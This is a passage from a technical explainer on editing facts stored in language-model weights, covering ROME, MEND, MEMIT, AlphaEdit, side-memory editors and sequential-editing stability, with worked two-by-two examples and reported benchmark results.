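The numerator of $u$ is the gap between what the layer should return for Mexico and what it returns now. The row vector $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$ determines how much of the correction every other input receives, because the update adds $u$ multiplied by $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}x$ to the output for an input $x$. The denominator scales the update so that the output for $k$ changes by the full gap.

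Nobody has a list of the keys that a trained model stores, so $K$ is unknown. But ROME needs only $C$, up to a constant factor that cancels out of the formula. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles, including keys for all tokens, not only names. Once they had this estimate, an edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

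The "rank one" in the name means that the change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. In GPT-2 XL, a column of 1,600 numbers and a row of 6,400 determine the change to all of the matrix's roughly ten million entries.

### A worked example

Take a memory with only two dimensions. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose the key $(1,0)$ has come up four times and the key $(0,1)$ once, so that

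$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit should make the key $k = (1,1)$ return $v = (1,3)$. At present it returns $(1,1)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. Then

$$C^{-1}k = \begin{pmatrix}0.25\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (C^{-1}k)^{\top}k = 1.25, \qquad u = \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix},$$

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

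Multiplying $W'$ by $(1,1)$ does give $(1,3)$. The last column of the table shows the result of ignoring $C$ and treating all directions alike.

| Key | Times stored | Output before | Output after | Movement | Movement if $C$ is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 4 | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0.4)$ | 0.4 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | $(0,1)$ | $(0,2.6)$ | 1.6 | 1 |

Using $C$ makes the edit move the common key less and the rarer key more. This reduces the total squared movement, which ROME minimises, from $4 \times 1^2 + 1^2 = 5$ to $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$. In a language model, using $C$ likewise shifts the change from common patterns of activation to uncommon ones.

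### How single edits turn out

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of false facts, to test ROME. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in almost every case for the original prompt, and in 96.4% of cases for rewordings. For questions about neighbouring subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning a single layer matched ROME on the original prompt and reached 87.9% on rewordings, but the true answer was still more probable for only 40.4% of questions about neighbouring subjects. This scoring is lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. The results also cover just one edit per model, whereas Jeong and colleagues tested thousands.

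One test of ROME edited a model to hold the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, the same wrong answer it gave before the edit.

ROME's edits work in one direction. After the edit about Mexico's president, the model should complete "The president of Mexico is" correctly. Completing "Claudia Sheinbaum is the president of" requires a separate edit, because that prompt has a different subject and therefore a different key.

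A few edits severely damage the whole model. Benz and colleagues reproduced a known failure that occurs when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. When they edited a model to place China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with "China", its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold. An edit to "The capital of Germany is" did not cause this damage, although "Germany" is also a single token. Earlier work had traced the problem to the denominator of $u$, which makes the update far too large when it is far too small. It is therefore safer to phrase the Mexican edit as "The president of Mexico is" than as "Mexico's president is", and to check the size of the update before saving the model.

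Even a successful edit may not resemble ordinary knowledge inside the network. Benz and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer of GPT-2 XL into word probabilities to see at which layer an answer emerged. In the unedited model, given the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (for South Africa) became the leading candidate at layer 42. After they used ROME to change his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" became the leading candidate at layer 24. This is only one fact in an old model, but the 18-layer gap suggests that the edit imposed an answer early and left the usual recall process largely unchanged.

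### MEND: training a network to write edits

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) had already taken a different approach, called MEND, in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. They trained a second network, a hypernetwork like the one in Doc-to-LoRA, to produce the weight changes.

MEND starts from an ordinary training step. Given the question "Who is the president of Mexico?" and the answer "Claudia Sheinbaum", standard software computes a gradient for each weight matrix, which shows how to shift the weights to make the answer more likely. Applying that gradient directly tends to teach the model little beyond this one sentence, so MEND first passes the gradient through the second network, which turns it into a better-targeted change.

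The obstacle is size. The gradient of a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to take in. Mitchell and colleagues used the fact that, for a single token, the gradient is the product of two vectors:

$$\nabla_W = \delta\, x^{\top}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the matrix, and $\delta$ measures how the error changes with the matrix's output. The editing network receives these two vectors, only 20,000 numbers in all, and returns two new ones, $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. The edit is

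$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{x}^{\top},$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$, and with the products added together when there are several tokens. Each product has the same form as a ROME update, a column times a row, but a trained network supplies both vectors where ROME uses a formula.

To train the editing network, Mitchell and colleagues needed a large set of practice edits. For each one, the software applies the edit, then tests the edited model on a rewording $x'$ of the question and on an unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$:

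$$\text{loss} = -0.1\,\log P_{\text{edited}}(y' \mid x') + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,P_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

Here $y'$ is the answer the edited model should give. The two terms express generality and locality in a form that an optimiser can use. Training adjusts only the editing network and takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for a model with more than ten billion weights. Once it is trained, each edit takes about a tenth of a second.

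On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, MEND's edits succeeded 88% of the time in tests that included reworded prompts, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. On T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights, the rates were 89% and 87%. MEND's success rate fell when it made many edits at once, from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 on a small model.

Mitchell and colleagues edited a small T5 model to name López Obrador, who held the office at the time, as president of Mexico. The edit worked, but the model also named him when asked for the vice president, an office Mexico does not have. The unrelated inputs in MEND's training are random, so they are seldom similar enough to the edit for training to penalise this kind of mistake. Meng and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. When they retrained MEND on CounterFact, its success on rewordings rose from 65.4% to 97.0%, while the share of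 neighbouring subjects that kept the right answer fell from 37.9% to 5.5%.

MEND is better when someone expects to make many similar corrections to one model over time, has practice examples of the same kind and needs each edit to be fast. It also accepts targets that are not triples. Mitchell and colleagues used it to change a model's verdicts on factual claims and its continuations of passages, neither of which supplies the subject that ROME requires. ROME is better for changing one fact about a named subject, because it needs no practice edits and did far less damage to neighbouring facts. MEND's editing network also learns from a particular model's gradients, so replacing the model probably means training the network again.

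*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) adapts this design to long series of edits, and *HiEdit* (2026) adds another network that selects which layers to change for each edit. *PropMEND* (2025) changes the structure of MEND's two losses, which it identifies as a major limitation, so that the model is more likely to learn a new fact's consequences too.

### Does tracing find the right layer?

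ROME's success seemed to confirm the theory behind it, because edits worked at the location where tracing had found the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing results were related to the success of the edits. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J had right, then used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strongest.

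A stronger tracing effect at a layer did not predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to only 94.8%. Many of the facts traced to layers well outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, but editing within that range worked for them too.

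ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% must reflect how bad the last layer is for editing. And when nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to predict. But the result held when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores for rewordings and neighbouring subjects, with fine-tuning in place of ROME, and with a second model and data set. They also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already had. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

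Their explanation is that a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer would work, and the finding by Yang and colleagues that fine-tuning worked almost anywhere in Llama. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that MLPs matter at the last subject token, which is where ROME works best on average. But tracing a particular fact does not reveal the best layer for editing it.

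Even for a single fact, tracing can lead to different layers when the prompt is reworded. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on the wording.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenged the inference that a successful edit shows where a model stores something, using truthfulness in place of a fact. An earlier method had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) in Alpaca-7B as encoding truthful answering. Adjusting those heads with that method made the model more truthful, while adjusting 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible adjustment to each set of heads, the random ones did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning attention throughout the model.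 Of 24 single heads tested at random, five were as effective on their own. The first comparison had shown only that the earlier method was poor at finding adjustments for the random heads.

Some newer results give tracing more support as a guide to where to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific in places with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Both studies compare layers or word positions in general, so they do not overturn the result of Hase and colleagues, which concerns individual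 facts.

Tracing can therefore suggest a range of layers to try, and people still use it for that. It has to be done on the exact model that will be edited. *Moir* (2026) found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. Choosing among the candidate layers still requires making trial edits and measuring the results.

### Where fine-tuning puts a new fact

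Causal tracing replaces hidden states, and a hidden state contains everything the model has computed up to that point, so the method cannot show whether a layer retrieved a fact or merely passed it on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by swapping weights instead. They fine-tuned four models on facts about invented films, such as which actors appeared together, and kept the original version of each. As a model processed a sentence, they could use the fine-tuned weights for some tokens and the original weights for the rest. If the model still produced the right co-star, the fine-tuned weights at those tokens were enough to recall the fact.

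The fine-tuned weights mattered at two places. At the first actor's name, they could add the new information to the hidden state. At the last token before the answer, they could retrieve it even when the original weights had processed the name. Nief and colleagues call the first effect enrichment and the second recall. Using the fine-tuned weights at both places restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere except these two places gave almost none. For some models and sentences, using them at just one of the two places was enough.

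In Llama 3 and Gemma, recall depended mainly on the MLPs in the final layers and the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. Recall was much weaker in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment of the four. Meng and colleagues developed ROME on GPT-2 XL, and its edits act at the subject, where enrichment happens. In newer models, such an edit may create only one of the two routes that fine-tuning would create, but this study did not test ROME edits directly.

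The evidence is limited because the models were small, most of the sentences followed templates, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. A smaller test with Wikipedia articles about real films gave the same overall pattern, but each route was weaker on its own. Facts learned in the original training may also work differently from facts learned in fine-tuning.

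### Several facts about one subject

ROME's key represents the subject and contains almost no information about the relation. Facts about Mexico's president, its foreign minister and its largest trading partner therefore share nearly the same key, and one matrix cannot return two different values for one key. If someone edits in a new president and later a new foreign minister, the second edit may overwrite the first.

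*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) named this problem same-subject editing and pointed out that most earlier work changed only one relation per subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) tested it with 100 false facts about a single John Smith. Its method collects all the edits about one subject and optimises a single value that satisfies them all, so the shared key has only one value to return.

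That solved the conflict but left another problem. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that models edited this way completed the original statements correctly but often failed when the same fact came up in a question or an instruction. This matters for agents because their users mostly give instructions. Liu and colleagues explain the failure by comparing two distances.

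The first is the tolerance radius $R$, the amount of random noise that the value $v$ can absorb before the answer becomes unreliable. $R$ averaged 92.9 for an edit to one isolated fact and 23.3 for edits to several facts about one subject. Each fact pulls the shared value in its own direction, and these directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the region of values that satisfy all the facts is small.

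The second is the deviation $D$, which measures how far the edit's output moves when a different wording changes the key from $k$ to $\tilde{k}$:

$$D = \|\Delta(\tilde{k} - k)\|$$

The keys hardly changed between a statement and a question, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet $D$ averaged 26.1, just outside the tolerance radius. Liu and colleagues attribute this to $C$, because its inverse magnifies movement in uncommon directions and rewording a prompt moves the key partly in those directions. When they replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, $D$ fell to 17.4.

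In the two-by-two example, suppose a rewording shifts the key by 0.1 in the rare direction. The edit's output then moves by 0.16 with $C$, but by only 0.1 without it. Including $C$ protects common keys but also makes the edit more sensitive to unusual changes in its own key.

Liu and colleagues argue that $C$ can be dropped because the protection it gives to everything else the layer stores is redundant. Keys for different subjects are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of around 0.04, and an update built from $k$ alone does not affect a key at right angles to $k$. $C$ made such a difference in the worked example because $(1,1)$ overlaps heavily with both stored keys.

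Their method, RoSE, replaces $C$ with the identity matrix and optimises the shared value over several phrasings of each fact. After editing with RoSE, Qwen2.5-7B got 86.7% of the edited facts right on instruction-style questions, compared with 75.5% for MEMIT-Merge and 50.5% for plain MEMIT. On rewordings, it scored 63.8%, compared with 52.8% for MEMIT-Merge. Locality was 63.3%, compared with 64.3% before editing. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

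The diagnosis is plausible but overstated in places. Liu and colleagues call the failure deterministic, yet MEMIT-Merge still answered three quarters of the instruction-style questions, so the averages of $D$ and $R$ don't determine what happens in individual cases. Their argument against $C$ also compares subjects only with other subjects. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from every kind of token, and keys for ordinary words might overlap with a subject's key more than another name's key does. The locality scores suggest that any such overlap did little harm in these tests, but they don't show that $C$ is unnecessary when thousands of small overlaps add up.

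RoSE did much worse with material closer to an agent's work. Liu and colleagues used it to store what people had said about themselves in long conversations, then tested the models on those facts. RoSE scored 21.9 out of 100 on Qwen and 24.5 on Llama, which was better than the other editors but far too low for a usable memory. It also has to install all the facts about a person together. If an agent learned a customer's address on Monday and a new phone number on Tuesday, it would have to install the address again along with the phone number.

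## Making many edits without damaging the model

An agent that writes trade correspondence may need the names of several thousand ministers, ambassadors and customs chiefs, and some of those posts change hands every month. An operator can edit the names into the model's weights all at once (batch editing) or one after another as the news comes in (sequential editing). Batch editing worked reasonably well by 2022, but sequential editing kept ruining models for years afterwards, and much of the later research is an attempt to explain why.

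### Installing a batch with MEMIT

ROME changes a matrix so that the new key returns exactly its new value. With thousands of new keys in one matrix, insisting on exact values leaves less and less freedom to protect everything else. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, gave up exactness. Their method, MEMIT, collects the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the gaps between the wanted and current outputs as the columns of $R$, then finds the change $\Delta$ that makes this sum smallest:

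$$\|\Delta K\|^2 + \|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2$$

The first term is the movement of the stored keys, which ROME also minimises. The second is the error left on the new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents this as the main difference between the two methods: ROME treats the new fact as an equality constraint, while MEMIT treats it as a least-squares target, which gives a direct formula for a whole batch. Setting the derivative to zero gives

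$$\Delta C + (\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^{\top} = 0, \qquad \Delta = RK_1^{\top}\big(C + K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

As in ROME, $C$ comes from Wikipedia text. A constant, typically 15,000, scales it and sets how strongly the old keys resist the change.

In the two-by-two example, where $k = (1,1)$ should return $(1,3)$, MEMIT's formula gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.22&1.89\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,1)$ now returns $(1, 2.11)$, so the edit has closed only five ninths of the gap. But the output for the common key $(1,0)$ changes by 0.22, compared with 0.4 under ROME.

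MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be safer. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used layers 3 to 8. The software first finds a vector $z$ that makes the model answer "Sheinbaum" when it replaces the hidden state at "Mexico" in layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply one sixth of the difference between $z$ and the current state at layer 8. This edit alters the input to every later layer, so the software runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply one fifth of the remaining difference. It continues in this way up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

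After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch, the false answer was more probable than the true one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer remained more probable 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, gave similar results. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method did poorly at changing which sport an athlete plays. The batch took 7.4 hours, mostly because the program computed the target vectors one at a time, though it could have computed them in parallel.

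Meng and colleagues also used ROME to insert 10,000 real facts, one at a time. Afterward, the model got 21.0% of them right, compared with 96.7% with MEMIT. The ROME edits also damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

### What goes wrong when edits arrive one at a time

Each sequential edit starts from a model that earlier edits have already changed. In the basic methods, $C$ describes only the original model's keys and not the new facts, so a later edit can overwrite an earlier one. The changes also accumulate in the same few matrices. As the weights grow, the edited layers add larger vectors to the residual stream than later layers received in training, and the model's general abilities begin to fail. The next edit then needs a larger correction because the damaged model is further from producing the target answer.

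*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) measured the early part of this decline by making up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one at a time. With MEMIT, the score on neighbouring facts fell continuously. MEMIT lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME, although fewer of its edits worked initially.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, looked for sudden failures in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B after edits with constrained fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Single ROME edits from CounterFact caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2. These were under 1% of the edits in the collection,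 so the problem had not shown up in average scores. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, most of the collapses came from edits with a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, a failure that Benz and colleagues later reproduced. In Llama 2, most came from edits whose subject was a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

The researchers pooled the 107 distinct edits behind these collapses into a hard set, chose 107 ordinary edits for comparison, and applied the edits in each set one after another. On the hard set, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded. The table shows Llama 2's results at the end of each sequence, with accuracy in per cent.

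| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | PIQA (physical common sense) | MMLU (four subjects) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37 | 78.5 | 36.9 | 18.6 |
| ROME, ordinary edits | 38 | 78.0 | 36.8 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT, ordinary edits | 100 | 70.7 | 28.3 | 1.2 |
| ROME, hard edits | 119 billion | 54.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT, hard edits | 68,500 | 52.6 | 24.7 | 0.1 |
| Guessing | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

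Fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model on both sets. These are 2024 results for methods that people have since repaired or replaced, but they established the useful habit of checking an edited model's perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is a much better indicator of damage than locality, and measuring it takes very little computing. Yang and colleagues found one edit that scored perfectly on locality although the model's perplexity had reached 6,275, and another that scored zero although the model was fine.

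### Moving edits out of the way of protected knowledge

MEMIT trades off preserving old knowledge against storing new facts. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off by allowing only weight changes that cannot affect the output for a chosen set of keys.

Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to protect. The software finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ and keeps those whose eigenvalue is zero. For any such eigenvector $q$,

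$$0 = q^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}q = \|K_0^{\top}q\|^2,$$

which is possible only if $q$ is at right angles to every protected key. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the matrix $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$ projects any vector onto the directions that the protected keys never use. A protected key $k_0$ has no component in those directions, so $Pk_0 = 0$. AlphaEdit multiplies every change by $P$ before adding it to the weights, and therefore

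$$(W + \Delta P)k_0 = Wk_0 + \Delta(Pk_0) = Wk_0.$$

The output for $k_0$ stays the same however large $\Delta$ is.

Suppose the two-by-two memory has to protect $(1,0)$. The only free direction is $(0,1)$, so

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $(1,0)$ still returns $(1,0)$, and $(1,1)$ returns $(1,3)$ as required. The unprotected key $(0,1)$ bears the whole cost, moving by 2, where ROME moved it by 1.6. (This leaves out a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep updates small. At full strength, that term would close only half the gap here.)

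If $(0,1)$ needed protection too, $P$ would be the zero matrix and no edit could change anything. Even with only $(1,0)$ protected, edits can overwrite each other. Suppose a second edit has to make $(2,1)$ return $(2,5)$. The only useful entry to change is the 3 in the bottom-right corner, which has to become 5. Then $(1,1)$ returns $(1,5)$, which undoes the first edit. To limit this, AlphaEdit penalises changes to what the keys of earlier edits return, but this protects them less strongly than the projection protects $(1,0)$.

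In a real model, even the protection is approximate. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 dimensions, and AlphaEdit samples 100,000 facts to build $K_0$. With that many varied keys, few if any eigenvalues are exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any below 0.01 as zero. Protected keys can therefore move slightly, and these movements can add up.

Fang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of them by the lenient scoring, and MEMIT on 65.7%. With AlphaEdit, the model's scores on six language tasks, including MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, held steady through 3,000 edits. With the older methods, those scores were close to zero after 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit still reduced specificity from 89.5% to 67.9%, because its projection protects a sample of keys and most of the neighbouring subjects in the test lie outside that sample.

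Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same editing scores as the original at 2,000 edits, then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000, success on all four models they tested was between 48% and 50%, about what guessing would give, since the test only compares the probabilities of two answers. They suggest that the free directions may have filled up. But GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if the free space only shrinks, and they leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B also lost general abilities. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and after about 5,000 edits it became much worse at telling which requests to refuse. An operator who edits only office-holders' names could therefore also change how an agent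 handles unsafe requests.

AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% success, but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the causes are Phi-3's merged weight matrices and an extra rescaling step after Gemma 2's MLPs, which would alter the edit before it reaches the residual stream. On the original three models, they found that text written after editing was often incoherent even when the edit scores were excellent. They could not tell whether the method or its published code was responsible.

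### Keeping edits in a side memory

If changes to the original weights interfere with one another, the edits could be stored separately. GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR all leave the original matrices unchanged and add a rule, called a router, for deciding when an edit applies.

GRACE keeps a list of entries at one layer, each containing a hidden state recorded from an edited prompt, a radius around it and a replacement output. If a new prompt's hidden state falls inside the radius, the software substitutes the stored output. Otherwise the model runs as before. WISE copies part of an MLP and trains the copy on the edits. It sends a prompt through the copy when the prompt's activations there differ enough from those in the original. MEMOIR also trains an added memory, but each edit can change only the small part that the edited prompt activates most. A later prompt uses that part if it activates a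 similar pattern.

A router can match too few questions or too many. If it misses "Who currently leads Mexico?", the model answers López Obrador, because the original weights still encode him as the leader. If it matches too broadly, the model answers a question about Guatemala with Sheinbaum. GRACE mostly misses questions it should match. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, GRACE scored 28.5% on reliability and 27.1% on generality for ZsRE questions, with perfect locality. The unedited model's scores were almost identical, so GRACE's locality was perfect because its edits changed almost none of the model's answers.

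RECIPE, which retrieves a learned prompt for each edit, fails in the opposite way. Its locality was 97.5% on ZsRE but 61.1% on CounterFact, whose questions differed from RECIPE's training data. LightEdit, which the same paper proposes, stores edits as text and uses a separately trained classifier to decide which ones are relevant to a question. It reached 99.7% locality on ZsRE and 97.8% on CounterFact, with reliability above 95% on both. LightEdit is a form of in-context editing, and its success suggests that a language model trained to judge relevance matches questions to edits better than a distance between hidden states does.

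False matches also become more likely as the memory grows. If an unrelated question has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given entry, a memory of 1,000 entries misfires on about 0.1% of unrelated questions. With a million independent entries, the figure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 63\%.$$

Real entries are not independent, and a system can use only the closest match. Even so, a router that works well for a thousand facts may need to be far more precise for a million.

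*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) shows another weakness of several editing methods, which score much lower when the edited model has to write its own answers. Many editing studies instead use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks whether it predicts each next word. Jung and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B both ways after editing it one fact at a time on a 3,000-case set. WISE's reliability was 47.9% with teacher forcing and 19.3% without it. GRACE fell from 31.0% to 3.5%, and AlphaEdit from 91.2% to 60.4%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for agents, because agents always write their own answers.

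GLIME, the same paper's own method, does change the weights. It fine-tunes the model on each new fact together with three old ones and some general examples of better and worse responses, and it blocks changes along directions that earlier edits used. Its reliability was 93.7% with teacher forcing and 83.0% when the model wrote freely.

### Why more edits can make a model steadier

In 2025, Thede and colleagues released WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of real changes to facts in Wikidata. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* cites it for the finding that editing methods which ignore earlier edits typically degrade after only a few hundred edits. This limits their use for keeping a model current, which could require that many edits each week.

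Some recent editors have nevertheless survived hundreds of thousands of WikiBigEdit updates. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that two of the sturdiest, UltraEdit and RLEdit, share a step that they call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the software records the input to the matrix and the gradient at its output, which shows how that output should change. It joins the two into one vector $z$, then subtracts a running mean $m$ and divides by a running standard deviation $\sigma$:

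$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

Both statistics cover every edit so far. UltraEdit then computes the weight change directly with a regularised least-squares formula, while RLEdit first passes the normalised vectors through a trained network.

To test how normalisation affects a long run of edits, the researchers applied the second half of a sequence with and without the first half. The later edits worked better when the earlier ones had been applied first, whereas with ROME they work worse.

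Their explanation is that gradients from different edits have a common part. Each gradient can be written as $\mu + \zeta$, where $\mu$ is the average over all edits and $\zeta$ is particular to one fact. If $\mu$ stays in, every update pushes the weights in the same direction, and a thousand updates push them a thousand times as far as one. The $\zeta$ parts point in many directions and mostly don't interfere with one another. Because $m$ is an estimate of $\mu$, subtracting it removes $\mu$ only approximately, but the estimate improves with every edit. Better estimates make the changes smaller and more independent, so the gradients drift more slowly and the estimates stay accurate.

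Ma and colleagues proved a version of this under assumptions that include slow drift, which they could check only indirectly. In their measurements, consecutive updates were almost at right angles, as predicted. Their editor, StableEdit, adds a short warm-up on a few extra edits and a fuller normalisation that accounts for correlations between dimensions.

The StableEdit paper describes the result of removing normalisation as a dramatic collapse, but the effect appears milder. Without normalisation, StableEdit scored 39.13% on WikiBigEdit edits to Mistral 7B, almost the same as the unedited model's 39.14%, and the other scores match just as closely. The edits had not worked, but they had not damaged the model.

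After 17,000 WikiBigEdit updates to Llama 3 8B, UltraEdit scored 79.6% on the edited questions and 73.5% on rewordings. After 500,000 updates, it scored 69.0% and 63.6%. So a longer history helps later edits but does not prevent a gradual loss of accuracy. Accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 38.9% before editing to 52.3%, probably because the edits also taught the model the benchmark's answer format. Ma and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per edit for UltraEdit, 0.10 for StableEdit and 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

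### How fast the weights grow

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* also examines why a batch of 10,000 edits can leave a model intact when the same edits made one after another destroy it. It explains this by comparing how large the total change to the weights can become after $t$ edits.

If each update ignores the earlier ones, its size has a fixed upper limit, and $t$ updates can add up to $t$ times that limit. AlphaEdit and similar methods include the keys of all earlier edits in the matrix that they invert. That matrix grows roughly in proportion to $t$, so update number $t$ shrinks like $1/t$, and the total grows like

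$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1t \approx \log t.$$

After 10,000 edits this sum is about 10, where the first method's total could be 10,000 times its limit. For a batch, the total change is a single quotient:

$$\Delta_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(C + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $r_i$ is the gap for edit $i$, measured on the original model. Both brackets grow in proportion to $t$, so the quotient stays below a fixed bound.

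The paper then shows how to reach the batch solution one edit at a time. With $A$ for the second bracket, including the newest key, its rule amounts to

$$W_{t+1} = W_t + (v - W_tk)\,k^{\top}A^{-1}.$$

The operator needs to store only $A$ and a copy of the original model, not the old edits. The software uses the copy to compute each key $k$ and target $v$. Sequential edits give exactly the same result as one batch for a single layer, or for several layers with independent targets. MEMIT's layers depend on one another, so its sequential result can differ from the batch result, and rounding errors also accumulate.

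The bounds are worst cases. They assume that keys and gaps stay limited in size, which stops being true once a model starts to collapse. The weights still grow within these bounds. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of the most affected matrix rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, instead studied how strongly to constrain each edit. For MEMIT, they define an edit's editability as $E = k^{\top}C^{-1}k$, with the scaling constant included in $C$, and prove that the edit closes a fraction $E/(1+E)$ of its gap. In the two-by-two example, $E$ is 1.25, which gives the five ninths found earlier. Edits tend to fail for keys in crowded directions, which have low editability, while edits for keys in sparse directions succeed easily but disturb unrelated answers more. A single constant is therefore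 too strict for some edits and too loose for others. Their editor, GEdit, adjusts the constant for each edit to reach a chosen $E$, and blocks all changes in the directions that account for most of the variation in ordinary keys.

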